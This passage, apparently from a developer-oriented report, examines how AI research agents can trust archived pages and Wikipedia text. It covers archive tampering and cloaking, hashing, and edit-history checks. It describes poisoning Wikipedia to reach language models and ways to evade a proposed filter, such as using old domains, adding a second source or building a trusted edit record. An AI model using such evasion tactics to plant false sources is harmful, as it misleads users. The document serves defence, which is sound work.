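Eight years later, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, tested eight archives against a different attacker, a website owner who wants to change the record of what the site published. Such an owner can prepare the page before an archive captures it. The researchers had the archives capture test pages they had made, then tried to change the archived copies. They succeeded with seven of the eight archives.

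| Archive | Changed using material archived later | Changed using the live web | Response the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Yes | Yes | Acknowledged the findings and discussed repairs |
| Archive.today | No | No | Acknowledged the findings and discussed repairs |
| Perma.cc | No | Yes | Repaired the weakness in April 2025 |
| Megalodon | In one viewing mode | In one viewing mode | Had repaired its main mode during the study, but did not reply |
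| Ghost Archive | Yes | Yes | Asked for details |
| Arquivo.pt | Yes | Yes | Asked for details |
| FreezePage | No | Yes | Asked for details |
| Conifer | Yes | Yes | Asked for details |

The Wayback Machine's 2017 protection was still in place, but it didn't cover all of the archive's own pages, and the researchers bypassed it. Archive.today resisted attack because it removes all active code from a page and keeps only the finished result.

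All eight archives were also vulnerable to cloaking, which is harder to fix. A website can show an archive's crawler different content from what it shows visitors, so the copy is false from the start. Perma.cc told the researchers that this was "hard to avoid". A site's owner could also block the archives that resist later changes, so that anyone who wants an old copy has to use an archive the owner can manipulate.

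Kirchner and colleagues tested only their own pages, so their study shows what a site's owner could do but not whether anyone has done it. For an allowlist, it also matters who controlled the page when it was captured. If a charity's domain changed hands in 2026, the new owner could not have prepared the page that an archive captured in 2019. The archived copy could still have the weakness Lerner and colleagues found if it relies on files from another domain that has since expired.

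An agent that reads only the stored text is safer than one that opens the archived page in a browser, because most of these later changes depend on the browser running code or loading extra files. *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (2017), on DSHR's Blog, similarly advises that legal evidence should rest on the data the archive collected rather than on the page as displayed. Reading the stored text doesn't help if the website gave the crawler a false page.

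A developer also can't rely on a hash of the page an archive displays, because the hash often changes between downloads. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days. They hashed every download, including the images and other embedded files. They got more than one hash for 88.45% of the pages, and a different hash every time for about one in six of those.

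Most causes of changes in an archived page are innocent. Archives add banners with current information, the page's code may behave differently each time it runs, and the closest available copy of an image can change as the archive grows. A hash of the stored file would stay the same, but archives don't usually let the public download that file. Some offer a page's original text without the banner and rewritten links, though even that sometimes varies. The developer therefore needs to save their own copy at t0 and hash that.

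### An archive that altered its own copies

Archive.today did best in the 2025 study, but Wikipedia's editors stopped trusting it within a year. The blogger Jani Patokallio had written about the identity of the site's anonymous operators. In January 2026, archive.today began using its visitors' browsers to flood Patokallio's blog with requests. On February 7, English Wikipedia's editors started a formal discussion about whether to keep linking to archive.today.

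On February 18 the editors found evidence that the operator had also altered archived pages. According to Mitchsavl in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, some copies had Patokallio's name in place of an alias the operator used. Two days later the editors decided to remove the links and eventually to block new ones. Mitchsavl counted almost 690,000 links, while heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* estimates more than 695,000, on about 400,000 pages.

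French Wikipedia also blocked the site. A Wikimedia administrator declined to ban it across all projects because too many wikis used it and one community's decision was not enough.

Some editors objected because Archive.today held the only surviving copy of many sources and the known alterations all came from one personal quarrel. One editor complained that the discussion had closed just over seven hours after the report of altered copies. Mitchsavl replied that an operator who had altered copies in a dispute could do so again, perhaps across large parts of the archive.

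Both sides had a point, and a hash would have helped settle the matter. A Wikipedia citation gives an archived copy's address and date but no hash of its text, so editors had no quick way to show that the other copies were intact. The few copies known to have been altered therefore cast doubt on the rest. Archive.today's technical defences didn't help, because they stop outsiders from changing a copy but not the person who runs the archive.

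The decision encouraged Wikipedia's editors to move to alternatives such as the Internet Archive and Ghost Archive. Neither has a comparable record of altering its own copies, but Kirchner and colleagues had changed pages in both from outside.

### Copies that archives can't make or can't show

Many news publishers now block the Wayback Machine from copying their articles because they fear AI companies will use the copies as training data. In April 2026, 23 news organisations were among 241 sites that denied access to its crawler. Lozo (2026) takes these figures from Wired in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* and adds that Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, was in talks to regain access. According to EFF, the New York Times uses technical barriers as well as the usual written instructions to crawlers.

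By May, more than 340 local American news sites were limiting the Internet Archive's access. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) takes that number from Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism. Many of the sites belong to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper owners.

Local newspapers can also close and lose their domains, as the *Ashland Daily Tidings* did. If a newspaper blocks the archive and then shuts down, there may be no independent record to compare with what the domain's next owner publishes. A developer who wants to pin such a newspaper has to save its articles before it closes, and copyright may limit how the developer can use them. The developer can keep a hash of each article without the same copyright concerns because it contains none of the text, but a hash can only show that an article has changed and can't restore the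 original.

Older archived copies can disappear too. The Wayback Machine used to obey a site's *robots.txt*, a file of instructions for crawlers, even for pages it had captured years before the file existed. A domain's new owner could therefore hide everything the previous owner had published. The Internet Archive's *Robots.txt meant for search engines don't work well for web archives* (2017) describes how the archived pages of closed businesses vanished when someone parked their domains. The archive received complaints about this almost daily and said it would rely less on these files in future.

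A year later, the Wayback Machine was still applying its old retroactive robots.txt rule. In April 2018 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid said that someone had fabricated offensive posts in archived copies of her former blog. The Internet Archive found no sign of tampering. A new robots.txt file then appeared on the live blog, and the Wayback Machine automatically hid all its copies of the blog. The Boston College Law Library's *Using Archived Web Content in Your Research* notes that the rule had let third parties remove content this way by acquiring a domain.

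A site's owner can now ask the Internet Archive to hide copies of the site, and must state which period to hide and when they controlled the site. The *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* form counts someone as having controlled a site if they held its domain name or hosting account for the relevant period. Under this definition, someone who bought a charity's domain in 2026 would have no claim over the copies from 2019. But the archive decides each request individually and doesn't promise an outcome. Its help page also still mentions robots.txt as a reason a site may be missing.

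There are signs that the rule doesn't always protect older copies. In *Instances of concealing previous ownership of domain name?*, Greenhalgh told other internet researchers about a domain whose current owner seemed to have had the previous owner's copies removed. Archive Team's volunteer-compiled *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine/Time exclusions* records a site that changed hands in 2006 but has no visible copies after June 2003, so about three years of the earlier owner's pages are hidden. The list doesn't record who requested the exclusion. It also records no visible copies of the fact-checking site Snopes from before October 2021, although Snopes is much older and a likely entry on an allowlist. A new owner probably has no right to hide a domain's earlier history today, but a developer shouldn't count on finding it.

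### What a sound pin needs

The best protection is a copy that the developer controls, made when someone vets the page. Once the page disappears, it is often too late to get one. In *Characterizing "Permanently Dead" Links on Wikipedia*, Nyayachavadi, Zhu and Madhyastha (2022) studied 10,000 dead links for which Wikipedia's software had found no usable archived copy. For almost half, the Internet Archive first tried to save the page months or years after an editor had cited it, and by then the link no longer worked.

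A developer who can't keep a copy should use several archives. In the Reid dispute, journalists found the disputed posts at the Library of Congress and archive.today after the Wayback Machine's copies disappeared. A forger would have had to get into all three archives, which DSHR's Blog considers improbable.

Using several archives adds protection only if they can fail independently. The Library of Congress runs its own installation of the Wayback Machine's software, so a weakness in how that software displays pages could affect both archives. Archive.today used different technology, which made its copy valuable in 2018, but its operator's later conduct means that nobody should rely on it alone. A page that only one archive could capture is somewhat suspect, because its owner may have blocked the others.

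Archives can also hold conflicting versions of a page. Nelson, a computer scientist who studies web archives, points out that someone with two archives can never be sure which is right. A hash of the text from t0 can identify the right version, because at most one of the conflicting versions will match it. The developer has to hash the text without the archive's banner and other additions, and store the hash outside the archives.

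For the CDC page, a complete pin might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Copy | The page as saved on October 15, 2025, on the developer's own server |
| Backup | Captures from the same day in two archives with different operators and software |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the saved file and of its main text, stored separately from the copy |
| Dates | When the software saved the page, and when a named person reviewed it |
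| Renewal | Compare with the live page daily; review any change within a day; review again after 30 days in any case |

The renewal rule also has to cover missed reviews. An agent can safely keep using an overdue copy of an article about a treaty, as long as it gives the copy's date. If the overdue copy is a page of drug warnings, the agent should stop relying on it, tell the user that it couldn't confirm the current advice, and link to the live page.

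## Checking a page's edit history before trusting it

A developer can review a few dozen pinned pages by hand, but not every change to the thousands of Wikipedia articles that an agent might open. Wikipedia keeps a public record of those changes, and an *edit-history check* is a rule for deciding, from this record, whether an agent should rely on an article's text. For example, the agent might ignore a paragraph that a new account added an hour ago but use one that has been there for two years. A developer can apply the same rule when choosing which revision to pin.

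### What the history shows

Wikipedia stores the text, time and author of each revision, usually with a short comment by the author describing the edit. Software can derive several other details from this data.

| Information | How software finds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a passage | Search for the earliest revision that contains it | Perhaps nobody has read it in all that time |
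| Author's record | Look up the account's age, number of edits and special rights | An attacker can build a good record with harmless edits |
| Reversions | Find revisions whose text is identical to an earlier one | This misses edits that someone undid only in part |
| Age of a source | Find the revision that first cited it | The author of the edit may also have written the source |

The comments in a page's edit history deserve little trust. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from July 2022, when someone without an account added "So, people don't have to see your ugly face" to the English article on balaclavas and described the edit as "grammar" in the comment.

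Software that dates a passage also has to check revisions from before any deletion. Otherwise, if a vandal deletes a section and a volunteer restores it, the software will date the section to the restoration and credit the volunteer with writing it.

### Three ways to wait

The simplest edit-history check is a *holding period*, the time a revision must remain unreverted before an agent may use it. The protection this gives depends on how the agent handles corrections.

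Suppose an article is accurate until someone adds a false statement at hour 0. An editor removes the statement *L* hours later, and nobody else edits the article. With a holding period of *T* hours, a developer could choose any of these rules:

- **Plain delay.** The agent reads the article as it stood *T* hours ago.
- **Survival.** The agent reads the newest revision that has stood for at least *T* hours.
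- **Survival with trusted reversions.** The agent follows the survival rule, but drops a revision as soon as a trusted editor undoes it.

The table shows when the agent would read the false statement if *T* is 24 hours.

| Rule | Removed after 1 hour | Removed after 72 hours | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | Hours 0 to 1 | Hours 0 to 72 | *L* |
| Plain delay | Hours 24 to 25 | Hours 24 to 96 | *L* |
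| Survival | Never | Hours 24 to 96 | 0 if *L* < *T*, otherwise *L* |
| Survival with trusted reversions | Never | Hours 24 to 72 | 0 if *L* < *T*, otherwise *L* − *T* |

Delay alone gives no protection on average. An agent that reads the day-old version of a page sees a false statement a day late, but for just as long as it stayed on the live page.

The survival rule blocks the one-hour edit completely but doesn't shorten the agent's exposure to the 72-hour one. When the editor removes the false statement at hour 72, the corrected article is a new revision, so it also has to wait 24 hours before the agent reads it. Until hour 96, the agent keeps reading the false version, a day after other readers see the correction.

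Accepting trusted reversions at once removes that extra day and shortens the exposure to 48 hours. Skipping the wait is fairly safe because a reversion restores text that has already passed the check. But the developer has to limit whose reversions count. Otherwise an attacker could use a reversion to remove a true paragraph, such as a drug warning, and every agent using the rule would drop it immediately.

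Even this rule does little about long-lasting edits, which cause most of the exposure. In the earlier example of 11 five-minute edits and one 30-day edit in a year, an agent reading the live page had an exposure of 8.2%. A 24-hour holding period with trusted reversions removes the short edits and shortens the long one by a day, which lowers the exposure only to 7.9%.

### Holding back a snapshot

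Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar defence against edits timed to enter a Wikipedia snapshot. The curator would copy an article, hold the copy for a period *T*, apply any reversions that trusted moderators made in that time, and then publish it. An attacker's edit would have to survive for all of *T*, so guessing when the article would be copied would no longer be enough.

By one estimate, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits on English Wikipedia that editors undo in time from 50% to 90%. These percentages, like the reversion times they are based on, leave out edits that nobody undid.

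The remaining edits are also a bigger problem for a snapshot than for a live agent. If an edit lasts 72 hours and the curator waits 24, the edit enters the snapshot and stays there even after editors remove it from the page. Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the proposal but do not report that Wikipedia adopted it. A model builder could do something similar without Wikimedia's help by taking a snapshot that is already a few weeks old and checking which of its passages editors have since removed.

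### Scores for individual edits

A holding period applies equally to careful corrections and obvious insults. Wikimedia runs models, hosted on its Lift Wing service, that estimate how likely editors are to undo a particular edit.

The language-agnostic model works in every language because it doesn't read the words. According to Wikimedia's *Language-agnostic revert risk*, it uses the age of the author's account, the author's number of previous edits and user groups, and changes in features such as the number of references, images and links. It wouldn't be able to tell whether an edit changed 5 mg to 50 mg or corrected a misprint. The multilingual model does read the changed text and covers 47 languages.

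Trokhymovych and colleagues, who built the multilingual model, tested it on edits from one week in July 2022. Editors had undone about 7% of them. Given one undone edit and one kept edit, the model scored the undone edit higher 88% of the time. On the same measure, Wikimedia's older system, ORES, scored 84%, and a crude rule that flags every edit made without an account scored 75%.

These results are respectable for a tool that tells volunteers which edits to check first, but an agent has nobody to review the flagged edits. When the model caught three-quarters of the edits that editors undid, only 28% of its flags were right. Out of 1,000 edits, 70 of them bad, it would catch about 53 and wrongly flag about 135. The model is fast enough for live use, with a median response time of one second.

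A revert-risk model may support a language but score its edits inaccurately. Wikimedia's engineers tested revert-risk scores on many smaller and medium-sized Wikipedias, plus the German and Japanese ones, using edits made since August 2024. For each Wikipedia, they chose the threshold at which the model would wrongly flag about 15% of the edits that editors kept. The table's percentages are calculated from the counts in *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, a page on Phabricator, Wikimedia's task tracker.

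| Wikipedia | Share of undone edits flagged | Share of flagged edits that editors undid | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 97% | 23% | 0.35 |
| German | 80% | 18% | 0.56 |
| Urdu | 80% | 1% | 0.26 |
| Hindi | 57% | 36% | 0.88 |
| Japanese | 56% | 9% | 0.78 |
| Malay | 30% | 14% | 0.94 |

Flagging edits at random would catch 15% of the bad ones, so the model was only about twice as good as chance on the Malay Wikipedia. On the Urdu one it caught most of them, but editors undo so few edits there that 99 out of 100 flags were false alarms. (They may also be missing some, in which case a few of those alarms were correct.)

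The thresholds vary too widely for a developer to use one everywhere. Wikimedia found this with Automoderator, a program that automatically undoes edits with high scores. Staff had estimated from the Indonesian Wikipedia that a threshold of 0.87 on the multilingual model would give an error rate of about 1%. They then tried it on 4,508 edits to the Simple English Wikipedia from the last week of January 2026. Automoderator would have undone about 580 of them, or more than 80 a day, but only 509 were actually undone. A staff member concluded in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* that the threshold was probably wrong for that wiki.

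Companies can get the scores through Wikimedia Enterprise, which includes "credibility signals" with every article it supplies. Besides revert risk, these signals include the editor's record, any restrictions on who may edit the article, and a flag for breaking news. In Wikimedia Enterprise's sample response, an editor with 1,632 edits over nearly two years had tried to simplify one cell of a summary table in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The model gave the edit a 72% chance of being reverted, so an agent that rejected everything above 50% would have rejected it.

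Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers use the probability-of-revert score to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next revision. Waiting can fail because the score describes a single edit, not the whole article. If someone adds a false paragraph and someone else then corrects a comma, the second edit may get an excellent score even though the article still contains the false paragraph. An agent therefore needs the score of every recent edit whose text is still on the page.

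The models also learned to predict which edits editors will undo, which differs somewhat from predicting which edits are false. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* states that the signals are not filters or judgements about accuracy.

### Reviewed versions on German Wikipedia

The German Wikipedia holds edits by people without accounts, or with new ones, in a queue. Until an established editor approves them, the article's normal address shows the last reviewed version. Edits by trusted editors appear at once. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) report in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* that an account needs at least 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments, to become trusted automatically.

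German Wikipedia's reviewers keep up surprisingly well. In June 2024, only 119 of its 2.9 million articles had never been reviewed, and 7,579 (about 0.3%) had changes waiting for review. *Page review statistics* (2024) reports a median wait of 29 minutes for edits by people who were not logged in. The mean was nearly 27 hours because a few edits waited much longer, with 5% taking more than three and a half days.

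A reviewed version is more useful to an agent than a holding period of the same length, because someone has at least looked at the change. An agent that opens the article as an ordinary visitor gets the reviewed version automatically. An agent that gets the text another way, such as from a database or a search engine's stored copy, should check which version it has.

Tran and colleagues measured the effect on 17 Wikipedias that use this software, comparing the year before each one introduced it with the year after. They counted the edits that readers could see before editors undid them. The monthly number of these edits fell by 1.78 standard deviations for people without accounts, a very large drop, and by almost as much for first-time registered editors. For registered editors who had contributed before, the fall was small and not statistically significant, as expected when the software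 publishes most of their edits immediately.

Reviewers mainly look for vandalism and obvious mistakes, so a reviewed article can still be wrong. In July 2025 the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung reported on a random sample of more than 1,000 German Wikipedia articles. *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?* (Smallbones and Kolbe, 2025) says the newspaper found problems in more than a third of them. *How reliable are German Wikipedia articles?* (Nieberg, 2026) puts the share with errors or outdated information at 40%. Some of the problems were old facts that nobody had updated. Waiting longer before trusting an edit would not have fixed these facts, and it delays the edits that update them.

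Few other editions offer the same protection. Only 24 Wikipedias had the software when Wikimedia stopped new installations in 2017, citing technical problems and the cost of running it. English Wikipedia uses a similar system on far fewer pages.

### False text that lasts

The invented card-game championship that Stoner describes in *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain* stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until late April 2026. Even a one-year holding period would have let it through. Tran and colleagues note that hoaxes and disinformation on Wikipedia often stay hidden for long periods.

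Lengthening the holding period until it catches such edits would make the agent badly out of date. If an article gets μ important corrections a year, at random times, the version the agent reads will lack at least one of them for a share

1 − e^(−μ*T*)

of the time, with *T* in years. Take the page of drug warnings from the previous section, which needs an important correction every two years. A one-day wait leaves the agent without a correction about 0.14% of the time. A 15-month wait, roughly what it would have taken to stop Stoner, raises that to 46%.

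Stoner chose an article that few people were likely to be watching. A paragraph's age is evidence of its accuracy only if someone who could spot an error has read it. Wikimedia Enterprise's data helps a little, because it includes the number of people who have asked to follow changes to an article (527 for the 2024 Olympics). Where that number is low, a developer could require a longer wait before trusting an edit. The delay would often do little harm, since an article about a card game from 1994 seldom needs urgent correction.

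Small Wikipedias have fewer people to remove bad edits, and they often lack reviewed versions. The revert-risk model also performs poorly on some of them.

A patient attacker can also build a good record. The language-agnostic model's inputs include an account's age and how much it has edited, and an attacker can improve both by waiting and making harmless edits. In the multilingual model, the most influential feature is whether the author has an account at all. On the German Wikipedia, an attacker who made 300 acceptable edits could then publish a false one without review. That is not much effort for a company promoting a product or a government spreading a story.

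Publishing vandalism detectors may also help attackers. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes a detector for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, and warns that people could use the published code and data to design edits that evade it. The researchers published them anyway so that volunteers could inspect and improve the system. Secrecy would fit poorly with how Wikipedia works, and someone who makes small, plausible changes may not need the code.

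### New footnotes to new websites

The footnote in Stoner's false paragraph may have made it look better to software as well as to people, because a model that counts references could treat the paragraph as an improvement to the article. To catch footnotes like his, which cite a website made for the purpose, Stoner proposes a filter that would flag a passage if all three of these are true:

1. Someone added it in the last *N* days.
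2. It cites only one outside source.
3. The source's domain was registered in the same *N* days.

Software could check all of this. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsed references with scoring models* offers articles' references in machine-readable form for every language, with two automated scores, Reference Need and Reference Risk. Registration dates are available from the public records described in the section on expired domains. They will also be on WikiSignals.org, a site for Wikipedia editors that covers more than 70,000 websites. English Wikipedia's own list of commonly discussed sources ranks only a few hundred, according to Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org*. A website registered last week is unlikely to be on either list, so it is safer to look up the date directly in the public records.

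With *N* at 30, the filter would have caught Stoner's edit in its first month, since he registered the domain and edited the article at almost the same time. By April 2026 it would have missed the edit, because neither the domain nor the paragraph was new anymore.

To fix this, the software should compare the domain's registration date with the date of the edit, and ignore how long ago either happened. A paragraph is suspicious if its only source was registered the same week it was written, even if that was years ago. This check would have flagged the championship no matter when it was run.

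The same two dates can also reveal links that may have been usurped. If an editor cited a website in 2015 but the domain's creation date is now 2024, the software can read an archived copy from before the change or ignore the source.

An attacker could evade Stoner's filter by registering the domain well in advance, buying an old one at auction that keeps its creation date, or publishing on a large blogging site whose domain is decades old. Adding a second source would also work, because the filter only flags edits that have one. The filter would also flag some honest edits, because a new festival, company or political campaign often has a new website and little press coverage. Nobody appears to have measured how many edits it would flag or how many of those would be false alarms. It seems best suited to making an agent look for a second, independent source, which takes little extra work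 when the alarm is false.

Another approach is to rate the source itself, using a model like the one D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2026) present in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, which assesses the reliability of the web domains Wikipedia cites. The model should be more useful for a dubious website that editors have argued about for years than for a new one.

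### What waiting costs

A holding period is most harmful when news breaks. If a regulator withdraws a drug in the morning, Wikipedia may mention it within minutes, but an agent that waits a day before trusting an edit will describe the drug as available until the next day. The agent could use the breaking-news flag in Wikimedia Enterprise's data to decide when to check other sources. It could also show the user the older text and mention that the article has since changed.

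Even without breaking news, waiting can do more harm than good. By the earlier estimate, an article that gets one harmful edit a month is wrong about 0.34% of the time, so a holding period can prevent errors for at most that share of the time. A one-day wait leaves the agent with outdated text for the same share of the time if the article needs an important correction slightly more than once a year. Above that rate, the agent would miss true corrections more often than it avoided false statements. The errors also differ in seriousness, since a missing drug warning may be worse than a silly insult, and a deliberate lie about a dose may be worse than either.

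The survival rule works poorly for busy articles, because new edits often replace a revision before it has lasted long enough to qualify. If an article gets four edits a day at random times, only about 1.8% of its revisions last 24 hours, so a new revision qualifies about every two weeks. An article edited every hour would almost never have a qualifying revision.

Checking the age of each passage separately solves most of this, since a sentence can be years old even if someone changed the next paragraph a minute ago. But when an editor changes "is the mayor" to "was the mayor", the agent has to wait before using the new sentence, and the old one is gone from the live page. The agent must either leave a gap or keep using a sentence that an editor has just corrected.

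Rules based on the author's record also reject good edits by newcomers, such as a doctor correcting a dose. In the 2022 test data, editors undid edits by people without accounts about eight times as often as those by registered users. ORES flagged them 20 times as often, and the multilingual model flagged them 9.5 times as often. But when the multilingual model caught three-quarters of the bad edits by people without accounts, editors had kept more than half of the edits it flagged.

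*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, a study of Wikipedia, found that automatic flags can make human moderation fairer. The flags had a much stronger effect on edits by registered users, whose mistakes moderators might otherwise have overlooked, than on edits by people without accounts. An agent that discards flagged edits doesn't get this benefit, because nobody examines them. Checking a flagged statement against its source would be fairer and probably more accurate.

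### Whether any agent does this

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have announced that its research agent checks Wikipedia's edit history before using an article. Some of Wikimedia Enterprise's customers may do so privately, since they already receive the signals. Triedman, one of the Cornell Tech researchers, told 404 Media that language models "export their trust to external content moderation strategies" on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, meaning that they rely on volunteers to do the checking.

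The technical obstacles are modest. Anyone can read a page's edit history, and according to a 2026 discussion among Wikimedia engineers, Wikimedia has set up a continuous feed of revert-risk predictions for each model. A developer could use a feed to keep a list of articles with risky recent edits instead of requesting a score each time an agent opens a page. But the check also requires knowing which revision the agent is reading. A search tool that returns only an address and some text doesn't identify the revision, so the developer would have to fetch Wikipedia articles separately, by revision number.
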